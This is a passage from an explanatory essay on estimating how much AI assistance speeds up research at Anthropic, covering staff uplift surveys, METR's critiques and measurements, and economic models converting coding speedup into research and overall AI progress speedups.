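Two months later, the median estimate for Opus 4.5 was 2x. Anthropic had recruited its 18 respondents mainly from the 30 staff who used Claude Code most, and each spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks before giving an estimate. Choosing heavy users could explain much of the rise from 1.25x to 2x. Better tools for running the model could explain some of the rest, since most respondents would rather have lost the new model than lost Claude Code.

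The choice of average also affects the conclusion. Anthropic had decided in advance that a median below 3x would count as evidence that the model was not yet close to automating its research. The median was below 3x, but the mean was 3.2x.

Answers for Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.3x to 8x, according to a LessWrong comment on the Redwood post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more*. The 8x answer alone raised the mean from about 2.2x to 2.5x. The median stayed the same between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and the mean fell, though few people would conclude that the newer model was less useful. Surveys of 16 to 18 people are too small to detect a change of this size.

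### The 4x for Mythos Preview

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked technical staff about their uplift "relative to zero AI assistance", which at least makes the baseline clear. METR describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people. The answers varied widely, and Anthropic reported their geometric mean, which gives very high answers less weight than an ordinary mean but more than a median. If three people answer 2x, 2x and 16x, the median is 2x, the geometric mean 4x and the ordinary mean 6.7x. Some of the reported increase from Opus 4.6 could therefore come from the change in statistic.

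A Redwood Research post objected that Anthropic had not made clear what the 4x figure measured or how much the company believed it. The post's own low-confidence guess was a serial uplift of about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. It argued that staff who had thought carefully about the question would give a number closer to 1.5x than 4x. If 4x were the true serial uplift, the post's median estimate for the arrival of the Automated Coder would move from four years away to 1.3 years. Anthropic later published more about the survey.

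Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, put the "total factor speed up" from coding models at 15–20% in a February 2026 podcast, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post. The staff median from the same month was 2x. Amodei seems to have meant the company's overall progress, so both figures could be right.

First impressions of a new model's speedup may also be too high. One commenter on the post suggests that people who have just received a model think of the tasks it has sped up, but not yet of the slower ones that now take most of their time. Anthropic found something similar when it followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real, but smaller than staff had first thought or different in kind. In some cases the model had carried out an approach that a person had specified.

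### The 12x polls

The 12x figure comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express gives it as the average among staff who used the company's most capable internal model, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae instead describes 12x as the highest speedup that staff reported, which would make the average lower.

METR called the polls very weak evidence partly because a gain for individuals is not an acceleration of the whole company, an objection that would apply even to a perfect survey. Infobae reports that METR's other reason was that people had put little effort into their answers, which also casts doubt on 12x as a measure of individual uplift.

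A quick poll is especially unreliable when uplift is this high. To tell 6x from 12x, respondents need to estimate accurately how long a job would have taken by hand, and they may not have done a similar job without AI for a year or more. *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* describes engineers who deliberately practised without Claude to keep their skills. Most of their colleagues presumably had less recent experience of working unaided.

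Respondents who thought of their present tasks may also have counted Cadillac tasks at the full time they would have taken by hand.

METR's report, as quoted by thezvi, found the staff interviews and surveys consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, but "challenging to interpret". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded to the report in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying that AI is speeding up the company's research but that it is hard to say exactly how much.

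### METR's criticism of the 16-person survey

The survey on Opus 4.6 also asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic relied mainly on the answers to this question when it argued that the risk of the model automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed that the risk was very low but said the survey provided little evidence for that conclusion.

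The lowest probability respondents could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought replacement almost impossible and someone who put it at 45% would have given the same answer. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

The wording also encouraged low answers. Anthropic told staff that the survey would help it decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a stricter level in its safety policy, and labelled the key table as being about abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five of the 16 respondents initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic asked those five what they meant and reported that they had misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on them, but following up only the high answers can only lower the total. METR also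 found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative in its original risk report.

These flaws would make the model look weaker, whereas the usual worry about staff surveys is that they make it look stronger. The same people can be biased in one direction when asked how much faster they work and in the other when asked whether the model could do their job. In a separate survey of 18 people about Mythos Preview, one respondent thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four saw a 50% chance that it could after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic did not hold follow-up conversations with the respondents, but suspected that doing so would have lowered these numbers.

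METR also recommended neutral wording, more respondents, and a description of how long each person had used the model. In its report on the survey of 349 workers, METR advises companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to question managers or productivity researchers instead of the people doing the work. Managers already judge whether spending on AI pays off, so they may give more grounded answers. But they still can't observe how the work would have gone without AI, and those who championed the spending have a motive to believe it worked. Outside experts can also be wrong, as the economists who predicted the result of METR's early-2025 trial were further off than the developers.

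Redwood Research prefers to survey staff who understand the different meanings of uplift and are interested in forecasting, even if they are not a representative sample, and would ideally have a third party question them. This makes sense if most people's answers only reflect how good the model feels to use. The drawback is that people interested in forecasting AI may share assumptions about how fast it is improving.

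### Whether a biased survey can show a trend

A survey that overstates uplift can still give the right growth rate if it always overstates by the same factor. If people report 1.5 times their true uplift, and the true figure rises from 1.2x to 2.4x, their reports rise from 1.8x to 3.6x, which is also a doubling. The error in METR's early-2025 trial was about this size: developers believed their uplift was 1.25x, and the trial measured 0.84x. Dividing the medians from METR's 2026 survey by 1.5 gives about 0.9x for March 2025 and 1.3x for March 2026. The increase is still about 50%, but a forecast would start from a much lower level.

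This works only if the error is a constant multiple of uplift. If people instead report twice their true gain, a rise from 1.25x to 2x appears as 1.5x to 3x, so 60% growth looks like 100%. If they add 0.4 to every answer, the same rise appears as 1.65x to 2.4x, or only 45% growth. The existing trials can't show which pattern is right, and in the Copilot trial by Peng and colleagues, people underestimated their speedup.

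A bias that grows as AI improves would be the most harmful kind, and the shift towards new tasks could cause it. In METR's example, when the speedup on pull requests goes from 2x to 5x, uplift on new tasks doubles but value uplift rises by only 58%. The bias could also grow if people's memories of unaided work fade and they come to overestimate how long it took. It could shrink if other respondents become as cautious as METR's staff.

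Changes in the survey itself have the same effect as a changing bias. Anthropic's figures rise from 1.25x to 12x in about thirteen months, but the respondents change from seven researchers to heavy users to participants in a large Slack poll, and the statistic changes from a median to a geometric mean. The figures for Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and the latest internal model are easier to compare, and they triple in about six months. Even that comparison is only valid if the wording and respondents were similar each time. The growing bias from new tasks may also affect it, because agents took over much more of the work during that period. The AI Futures Project nevertheless uses Anthropic's surveys to estimate how quickly uplift doubles.

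METR's own trend is not affected by changes in sample or wording, because the same people answered the same question about all three dates. But they answered for all three at once, and someone who believes that AI is improving steadily may give numbers that fit that belief. METR's quality filter also treated reports of falling uplift as a sign of a poor response, though it removed too few people for this to matter much. The medians imply that uplift rose by about 50% in the year to March 2026 and that respondents expected it to rise by 25% in the next, far slower than the growth at Anthropic.

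METR hopes to survey the same people again and compare what they report for 2027 with the 2.5x they predicted. It would also like to see its questions used inside the major AI companies. If Anthropic used them, its staff might still report much higher uplift than METR's respondents did, but differences in question wording could no longer explain the gap.

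## From faster coding to faster AI research

Surveys and code counts describe how AI assistance affects people's work, but forecasters want to know how much it speeds up AI progress. Estimating that takes two steps. The first is to convert coding uplift into researcher uplift, which covers a researcher's whole job, including the parts that are not coding. The second is to convert researcher uplift into a research speedup, which is smaller because research also needs computing power.

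### Amdahl's law

The simplest calculation assumes that the mix of work stays fixed. Suppose coding took a share b of a researcher's time before AI, and AI makes it g times faster without affecting anything else. The same work now takes 1 − b of the old time for everything else, plus b/g for the coding, so

uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − b + b/g)

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the same argument about programs that can use extra processors for only part of their work. Even if coding took no time, uplift could not exceed 1 ÷ (1 − b).

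| Share of time on coding before AI | Coding 2x faster | Coding 8x faster | Coding 100x faster | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 1.14x | 1.28x | 1.33x | 1.33x |
| 50% | 1.33x | 1.78x | 1.98x | 2x |
| 75% | 1.60x | 2.91x | 3.88x | 4x |
| 90% | 1.82x | 4.71x | 9.17x | 10x |

For someone who spent half their time coding, raising the coding speedup from 8x to 100x would add very little to overall uplift. A small speedup on the other half of their work would add more. If AI made coding 8x faster and everything else 1.3x faster, uplift would be 1 ÷ (0.5/8 + 0.5/1.3), or 2.24x, which is above the 2x ceiling from speeding up coding alone.

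Amdahl's law gives uplift on old tasks, so it tends to understate the value people gain when they can choose their work.

### Letting researchers change the mix

To allow for changes in the mix, economists use a production function, a formula that turns amounts of different inputs into an amount of output. The most common one is the Cobb-Douglas function. For a researcher who produces code and other work, it is

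Y = q_n^β × q_o^(1 − β)

Y is the value of the research. The inputs q_n and q_o are the amounts of code and of other work, each measured relative to its amount before AI, so Y starts at 1. The exponent β is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI. METR's square-root formula for the value of documents and pull requests has this form, with β equal to one half.

A researcher who maximizes Y under this formula spends the same share of time on coding however fast coding becomes. If coding becomes g times faster, the researcher produces g times as much code and the same amount of other work, so the uplift is g^β. With β at 0.5 and coding 8x faster, the uplift is √8, or 2.83x, compared with 1.78x under Amdahl's law.

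The constant share of time is a strong assumption. The constant-elasticity function, usually called CES, relaxes it by adding the elasticity of substitution σ, which is low when one kind of work is a bottleneck for another:

Y = [β × q_n^ρ + (1 − β) × q_o^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

If the researcher divides their time in the best way both before and after AI arrives, the uplift U is

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

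Setting σ to 0 turns the formula into Amdahl's law, where extra code adds nothing without more of the other work. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When σ is above 1, the researcher can increasingly replace other work with code, for example by running many quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

Nobody has measured σ for AI research, yet it greatly affects any estimate of researcher uplift based only on how much faster coding has become. If researchers spend half their time coding and coding becomes 8x faster, their uplift is 1.78x at σ = 0, 2.83x at σ = 1 and 4.5x at σ = 2.

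### From 8x as much code to 2.8x as much research

In July 2026, Kwa found a way around much of this uncertainty by starting from the amount of code people produce instead of the speed at which they produce it. Call the increase in code output M, which is 8 in Anthropic's figures. Code output depends on both the speed of coding and the time people give to it, and in the CES model the two combine as

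M = g^σ ÷ U^(σ − 1)

For any assumed σ, this equation and the previous one together give the coding uplift g and the researcher uplift U. Kwa set β at 0.5, roughly the median of what the people he asked considered reasonable, and assumed that AI helped only with code. For comparison, the last column shows what the same σ would imply if the 8x referred to coding speed.

| σ | Coding uplift needed for 8x as much code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift | Researcher uplift if coding were 8x faster |
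| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | impossible | – | – | 1.78x |
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x | 2.00x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x | 2.18x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x | 4.50x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x | 5.70x |

Researcher uplift stays between 2.75x and 2.91x for any σ from 0.5 to 2 because two effects largely offset each other. When σ is high, researchers move time into coding, so part of the 8x comes from extra hours and the implied speedup is smaller. But a given speedup is also worth more, because code can substitute for other work.

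Near σ = 1, the change in the logarithm of U is approximately

β × (1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

The term −ln M reflects the smaller speedup, and (ln M)²/2 reflects its greater worth. They cancel when ln M is 2, or M = e² ≈ 7.39. Anthropic's 8x is close to that, so with β at 0.5, raising σ by 1 changes researcher uplift by only about 2%.

This is a coincidence of the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic later reported more than 45x as much code for the third quarter. If that figure is measured the same way, the formulas give a researcher uplift of 3.7x at σ = 0.5 and 12.2x at σ = 2, so the elasticity σ is now one of the most important unknowns.

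The result also depends heavily on β, the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Under Cobb-Douglas, 8x as much code gives an uplift of 1.9x if that share was 30%, exactly 2x if it was a third, and 4.3x if it was 70%. Kwa acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the share and writes that a more thorough analysis should vary it.

### Why strict bottlenecks don't fit

The 8x figure also limits how low σ can be. If σ were 0, researchers would have no reason to increase their code output by a larger factor than their other work. A researcher who spent half their time on coding before AI could then at most double both, even if coding became instant. For code output to reach 8x, coding would need to have taken at least 87.5% of their time.

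Low values of σ above 0 are possible but would require researchers to divide their time in an unusual way. At σ = 0.3, coding would have to be about 114x faster, and researchers would now spend only 3.5% of their time on it. Kwa thinks it is reasonable to believe that the coding speedup is below 23x and that contributors spend more than 17% of their time coding, which together imply a σ of at least 0.5. Anthropic could test this by recording how its staff divide their time.

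Demirer and colleagues had found a much lower elasticity, about 0.25, in their study of code on GitHub. But their figure concerns the steps between code and a release, such as review and testing, while Kwa's describes a trade-off between coding and everything else a researcher does, including deciding what to investigate.

Kwa infers from the extra code that it must be worth writing. Someone who believes that research has severe bottlenecks could instead conclude that the code is not worth writing. In that case, people are dividing their time badly, and the 8x figure is weak evidence about σ or about research.

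### Verbose and barely useful code

At a 50% coding share, researcher uplift falls below 2x only if useful code output has risen less than fourfold. For that to be true, at least half of the 8x code output would have to be padding or nearly worthless code.

Verbosity alone could nearly account for that. Kwa's rough correction for it leaves about 4.4x as much code and an uplift of 2.1x. Uplift is lower still if AI helps most with the code that matters least. Kwa models this by assuming much larger speedups for low-stakes code than for high-stakes code. If half of coding time went to each before AI, 8x as many lines could mean that low-stakes code is written 22.6x faster and high-stakes code only 2.8x faster, for an uplift of 2.49x. Across the splits he finds plausible, uplift is 2.33x to 2.66x before correcting for verbosity and 1.84x to 2.08x afterwards.

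Cadillac tasks also inflate the count. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web interface for watching long agent runs and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Kwa argues that if AI speeds such code up by less than 25x, an hour spent writing that code by hand would have been worth at least 1/25 of an hour spent on core code. In the CES formula, each extra piece of code is already worth less than the last when σ is low, so a further discount is justified only if people write more low-value code than the formula predicts.

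Other considerations suggest a higher figure. If AI made the non-coding half of the job even 1.3x faster, the 2.83x would become 3.22x. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5x, and he thinks the figure would be below 2x only if verbosity, low-value code or poor use of time had unusually large effects.

Colleagues at METR disagree. Nate Rush, who helped lead the early-2025 trial, accepted that a 2x uplift for a single researcher was plausible but thought Kwa had drawn too much from one metric. Rush pointed out that if AI code is 1.5x as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is nearer 2.5x, which would give an uplift of about 1.6x. He also questioned the metric because it counts everyone who merges code at Anthropic, including people who build products, whose extra output may not speed up research.

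These objections are hard to dismiss because the corrections multiply. Neither Rush's 1.5x nor his halving is extreme, but together they remove two thirds of the measured increase. The 2.8x is therefore a good estimate of what the 8x would imply if new code were as valuable as old code, but it probably overestimates the uplift from coding agents alone.

### Serial and parallel uplift

Kwa's figure is a serial uplift, meaning that everyone would have to work 2.8 times as fast without AI to match it. A parallel uplift of 2.8x, which is equivalent to having 2.8 times as many people, would be worth less, partly because some of them would try the same idea. Extra people also can't shorten a chain of experiments in which each one depends on the result of the last. One common way to express the difference is

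serial uplift = (parallel uplift)^λ

where λ is between 0 and 1. To take an illustrative value, if λ were 0.5, a parallel uplift of 4x would equal a serial uplift of 2x, and matching a serial uplift of 4x would take 16 times as many people.

The distinction affects which survey answers can go directly into a forecast. METR's question about how many copies of yourself your team would need measures parallel uplift, so forecasters need to convert its answers before using them in a formula that takes serial uplift. The question about how many months the same work would take without AI is closer to a measure of serial uplift.

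### Adding computing power

Researchers at AI companies test their ideas by training and running models, which takes many specialised chips. If every researcher worked twice as fast but the company had no more chips, many of the extra experiments would have to wait.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research represents this with another Cobb-Douglas function:

research speedup = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is the serial uplift of the company's staff, and C is the factor by which its computing power for experiments grows. The exponents add to 1, so doubling both L and C would double the pace of research. AI assistance by itself raises L and leaves C at 1. Kwa's uplift of 2.83x would therefore speed up research by 2.83^0.55, or 1.77x. With C still at 1, doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5x.

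The formula describes the pace of AI research and development, mainly better algorithms. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and a third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly affect, so

speedup in overall AI progress = 2/3 × research speedup + 1/3

Doubling overall progress then takes a research speedup of 2.5x and a serial uplift of about 5.3x. The 3.5x and 5.3x are easy to confuse because each is an uplift that would "double progress".

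| Serial uplift | Where the figure comes from | Research speedup | Speedup in overall AI progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.55x | Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic, April 2026 | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| 2.5x | Kwa's overall estimate, mid-2026 | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 2.83x | Kwa's Cobb-Douglas result | 1.8x | 1.5x |
| 3.5x | Needed to double research and development | 2.0x | 1.7x |
| 4x | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 2.1x | 1.8x |
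| 5.3x | Needed to double overall progress | 2.5x | 2.0x |
| 12x | Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | 3.9x | 2.9x |

The exponents are based on judgement rather than measurement. Greenblatt finds both 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible as the exponent for labour, with the rest going to computing power. Doubling overall progress requires an uplift of 3.7x if the labour exponent is 0.7 and 21x if it is 0.3. He also doubts that the same formula would hold if either input grew more than about thirtyfold.

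The formula also leaves out diminishing returns. It gives effective research effort per month, but discoveries may need more effort once researchers have made the easy ones. This matters most when computing power grows too. Kwa notes that it is tripling every year, which multiplies research effort by 3^0.45, or about 1.6. If it grew 8x over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5x, the formula would give 5.1x as much effort. Kwa worries that only the part due to labour counts towards Anthropic's safety threshold, which refers to AI doubling the pace of progress. Progress might speed up by less than 5.1x if discoveries become harder, but it could still speed up a great deal before the company reached the threshold.

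### The April 2026 dispute over what would double progress

Anthropic and Greenblatt disagreed about this conversion when the company assessed Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff had reported an average uplift of 4x, a result the company said it took seriously and found consistent with its own experience of the model. But it judged that the acceleration fell well short of doubling overall progress and was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". It estimated that doubling overall progress through staff productivity would require about ten times the uplift it observed.

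Ten times 4x is a serial uplift of 40x, which Greenblatt thought would speed up progress by far more than 2x. His own model requires only 5.3x for a 2x speedup, and he understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about 8x. If a 2x speedup required 40x, the exponent on labour in his formula would be only about 0.25, below the range he considers plausible.

The two sides may have been talking about different quantities. Greenblatt suspected that the survey figure mostly reflected general impressions, and he allowed that Anthropic might have meant this figure would have to reach 40x before progress really doubled. He would have agreed with that claim, since he thought the true serial uplift was far below 4x. Shortly before the announcement, he had estimated in *My picture of the present in AI* that the serial speedup on research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was about 1.6x, up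 from 1.4x at the start of the year. Kwa also attributes most of the gap between his figures and Anthropic's to the difference between researcher uplift and overall progress, but he could not examine Anthropic's method because the company had not published it.

Anthropic also suggested in its assessment that even if AI had caused Mythos Preview to arrive ahead of trend, earlier models would have been responsible, so the acceleration would be weak evidence about Mythos Preview itself. Greenblatt disagreed because if weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, a stronger one should produce more.

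A month later, METR (2026) made a related criticism of Anthropic's February risk report. The company had focused on whether AI could fully automate its research, and METR thought it had missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before that point. Under Greenblatt's formula, staff with a serial uplift of 5.3x would double overall progress while the company still employed all of them.

### Measuring the pace directly

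The calculations so far infer the pace of AI progress from how much AI speeds up people's work. In its eleven-week investigation of Anthropic, METR instead tried to measure that pace from the models themselves. It had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. According to extracts quoted by thezvi, index scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's models had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

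METR's judgement was more cautious than the interval alone would imply. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3x or 3x. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks. Infobae reports that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary growth look like an acceleration.

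Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported an acceleration of 1.7x. METR's figure is higher because it added newer, unreleased models. Anyone who tracked only public models would have had weaker evidence of a change.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

A faster rise in scores does not by itself show that AI assistance caused it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method, like the one behind these models, could speed up progress even if AI gave researchers no help.

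METR was confident that computing power for training could not explain the change in pace, because Anthropic's training runs were growing, but no faster than before. According to Infobae, METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It stressed that this share was very uncertain and that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

The public can't check how METR arrived at 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The index can show that the pace changed but not why, so the attribution to AI depends more on the redacted evidence than the 1.9x does. METR's team also disagreed about how to interpret what they saw. However, Anthropic didn't pay METR, and the team was free to reach its own conclusions and had access to internal data that no survey or public code count provides.

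Researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up their work mainly by assisting them. As METR understood it, AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though there were signs that this might change soon. METR saw no shortage of computing power, data or ideas that would clearly stop further acceleration in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

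McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said Anthropic planned to share its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks.

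In August, Anthropic said in its risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR, which also read a private version of the report, said the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had said in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The filing is therefore not an independent measurement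 showing that the pace of progress has already doubled.

METR found that progress had roughly doubled by the time staff were reporting an uplift of 12x, well before their reports reached 40x. In the April dispute, this favours Greenblatt's conversion over Anthropic's, though AI was not the only cause and the polls are a poor measure of serial uplift. But Greenblatt had underestimated the acceleration. According to thezvi, he had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

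### An illustration: the 12x polls and the measured pace

If the 12x from the October polls were a true serial uplift, Greenblatt's formula would give a research speedup of 12^0.55, or about 3.9x, roughly double the 1.9x that METR measured. But benchmark scores also depend on the size of training runs, so overall progress is the fairer comparison. A 12x uplift would imply an overall speedup of about 2.9x, just above the top of METR's confidence interval.

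The polls also cover a different period from the 1.9x. They are about the newest model in October, whereas the 1.9x covers the whole year since October 2025, and models finished in the autumn contain research from months earlier. Staff had reported much lower uplift earlier in the year. If uplift was 2x from November to March, 4x from April to June, 6x from July to September and 12x in October, it averaged about 4.3x over the twelve months.

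Working backwards gives a similar number. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, it raised the pace of overall progress from 1x to about 1.7x. Under Greenblatt's formula, that requires an average serial uplift of about 3.8x. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because staff already had some AI help in the earlier period METR used for comparison.

The agreement between 3.8x and 4.3x only weakly supports the surveys, because it depends on the choice of exponent. If the exponent on labour is 0.7 instead of 0.55, the measured pace implies an average uplift of only 2.8x, which would mean that staff had exaggerated. If it is 0.3, the pace implies about 11.5x, and the survey answers would be far too low. METR's measurement makes it hard to believe that AI was barely helping Anthropic's researchers in 2026, but a precise figure for their uplift requires a better estimate of how much AI research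 depends on people and how much on computing power.

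## What happens to uplift as AI nears full replacement

The uplift figures so far are for people who still do much of the work themselves. As AI takes over more of it, uplift rises slowly at first and then very steeply, and eventually AI may be able to do the job alone. To predict from today's uplift when that will happen, forecasters need to know what uplift will be at that point.

### Why the last few percent matter most

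Let f be the share of a job that AI does at almost no cost in human time, counting each part of the job by the time it took before AI. The person still spends 1 − f of the old time on the rest, so by Amdahl's law

uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

| Share AI does (f) | Human hours left from 40 hours of work | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 30 | 1.33x |
| 50% | 20 | 2x |
| 75% | 10 | 4x |
| 90% | 4 | 10x |
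| 95% | 2 | 20x |
| 99% | 0.4 | 100x |

If AI takes over half of a person's 40 hours of work, the person saves 20 hours and uplift rises from 1 to 2. Increasing AI's share from 95% to 99% saves only another 1.6 hours, but uplift rises from 20 to 100.

The share f is a different quantity from the share of code that AI writes, which was over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026. Engineers there still spent time instructing Claude and checking its code, and the code Claude wrote may not be the code that used to take them the longest.

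The last few percent may also include things that better coding agents don't speed up. In an exercise that simulated work with much stronger AI, METR (2026) sketched a future research project lasting about 42 days. Agents worked for only about 8 hours of that time, not counting running evaluations. Human work, evaluations and reviews took up the other 1,000 hours or so. Doubling the agents' speed would have shortened the project by about 4 hours. METR expects people to adapt to such bottlenecks, so real projects probably won't be quite this lopsided.

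### The Automated Coder

By definition, an Automated Coder is worth more to the leading AI company than its human software engineers. If the company cared only about getting code written, this would be true once AI alone produced as much code as the engineers could without AI.

Under the test in a footnote to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a present-day AI company that replaced all its human coders with an Automated Coder would work as fast as it would with those coders and no AI. The AI can use up to 5% of the company's computing power. Without that limit, the company could make up for a slow AI by running more copies of it.

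The group's earlier milestone, the superhuman coder, was much more demanding. That AI had to match a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies each.

The Automated Coder can arrive while human coders are still very useful. Write H for the output of humans alone, A for the output of AI alone, and B for the output of both together. Then

uplift = B ÷ H

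gain from keeping humans = B ÷ A

The Automated Coder arrives when A equals H, which is also when these two ratios are equal. Uplift doesn't depend directly on A, so to calculate uplift at that point, forecasters have to make an assumption about how much humans and AI add to each other.

### An illustration: uplift at the replacement point

A hypothetical company has a long list of identical coding jobs, each of which takes 10 hours by hand. AI does 90% of each job almost instantly. The remaining 10% is hard, and a person needs 1 hour for it.

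Now suppose AI becomes just good enough at the hard part to match humans working without AI, who finish one job in 10 hours. The AI spends all 10 hours on the hard part, which it does at a tenth of a person's speed. If AI-assisted humans and the AI work on separate jobs, the humans finish 10 in that time and the AI finishes 1. Humans without AI would have finished 1, so uplift is 11x.

The same reasoning gives a general formula for uplift at the moment of replacement:

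uplift = 1 ÷ (1 − f) + 1

The first term is what humans achieve when AI does the easy share for them, and the 1 is what AI achieves on its own. If AI is equally good at every part of the job, f is 0 and uplift is 2x, because the AI is a second workforce of the same size. If f is 95%, uplift is 21x. The Automated Coder could therefore arrive when uplift is almost any value from 2x upwards, depending on how uneven AI's abilities are.

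The 90% example can continue past the point of replacement, as AI gets faster at the hard part.

| AI's time on the hard part | Jobs per 10 hours, AI alone | Jobs per 10 hours, both | Uplift | Gain from keeping humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can't do it | 0 | 10 | 10x | no limit |
| 10 hours | 1 | 11 | 11x | 11x |
| 1 hour | 10 | 20 | 20x | 2x |
| 0.1 hours | 100 | 110 | 110x | 1.1x |

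Uplift barely changes when the Automated Coder arrives. An AI that produces nothing by itself gives an uplift of 10x, and one that could replace the whole coding staff gives 11x. No trial or survey could reliably detect that difference. The gain from keeping humans, rather than letting the AI work alone, changes far more. It falls from an unlimited multiple, when the AI alone produces nothing, to 11x.

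An uplift of 20x could also mean three different things. AI might do 95% of the work and be unable to do the rest. It might do just under 95% and have reached the replacement point. Or, as in the third row, it might do 90% at almost no cost and, working alone, produce ten times as much as humans working alone.

People are equally productive in every row of this example, finishing one job per hour, compared with a tenth of a job before AI. They matter less because AI produces so much more than they do, but the company might still want to keep them if it had enough work.

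The example leaves out supervision. If a person had to spend 6 minutes approving each job, the company could finish at most 100 jobs per 10 hours of human time, so uplift could not exceed 100x, however fast the AI became.

### Can a speedup for coders predict AI that works without them?

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected to using uplift to predict the Automated Coder at all, because AI that greatly multiplies human coders' output may still produce nothing without them. The reader thought evidence of AI working independently should count for much more than evidence of speedups.

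The reply was that AI is gradually taking over coding and will eventually do all of it, so uplift is a valid proxy for how close AI is to full replacement. The reader answered that the proxy could be wrong in either direction. Managers might start giving work directly to AI well before coders reached an uplift of 32x, the AI Futures Project's median for the milestone, or the best coders might pass 32x before any manager could do without them.

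The illustration shows that the reader's point is logically correct, since the same uplift is consistent with an AI that can do nothing alone and with one that is better than the whole staff. The reply is still reasonable if AI's ability at the hardest tasks improves predictably as AI takes over a larger share of tasks. The AI Futures Project assumes this in its model, so the 32x figure is only as reliable as that assumption.

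### Task difficulties and the automation curve

The model's automation module, which calculates coding uplift, treats coding as many tasks of different difficulty. A task's difficulty is the level of AI capability at which AI can first do it. The model measures capability in effective compute, the amount of computing power that today's training methods would need to produce an equally capable AI.

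The share of tasks that AI can do follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. An ordinary logistic curve has a convenient property here. Each time effective compute grows by a given factor, the ratio f ÷ (1 − f) also grows by a fixed factor. If the automated tasks take no human time, then

uplift − 1 = f ÷ (1 − f)

so uplift − 1 grows exponentially as long as effective compute does. This is a good reason to extrapolate uplift − 1, as the AI Futures Project does, instead of uplift itself.

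An ordinary logistic curve approaches 100% but never reaches it. The AI Futures Project considers this unrealistic because it would mean humans always remained better than AI at some important coding tasks. It therefore uses a curve that levels off above 100%, by default at 105%, and treats every task as automated once the curve passes 100%.

In the following illustration, the ratio f ÷ (1 − f) triples with every tenfold increase in effective compute. Uplift is again 1 ÷ (1 − f).

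| Effective compute, relative to the start | f on an ordinary curve | Uplift | f on a 105% curve | Uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
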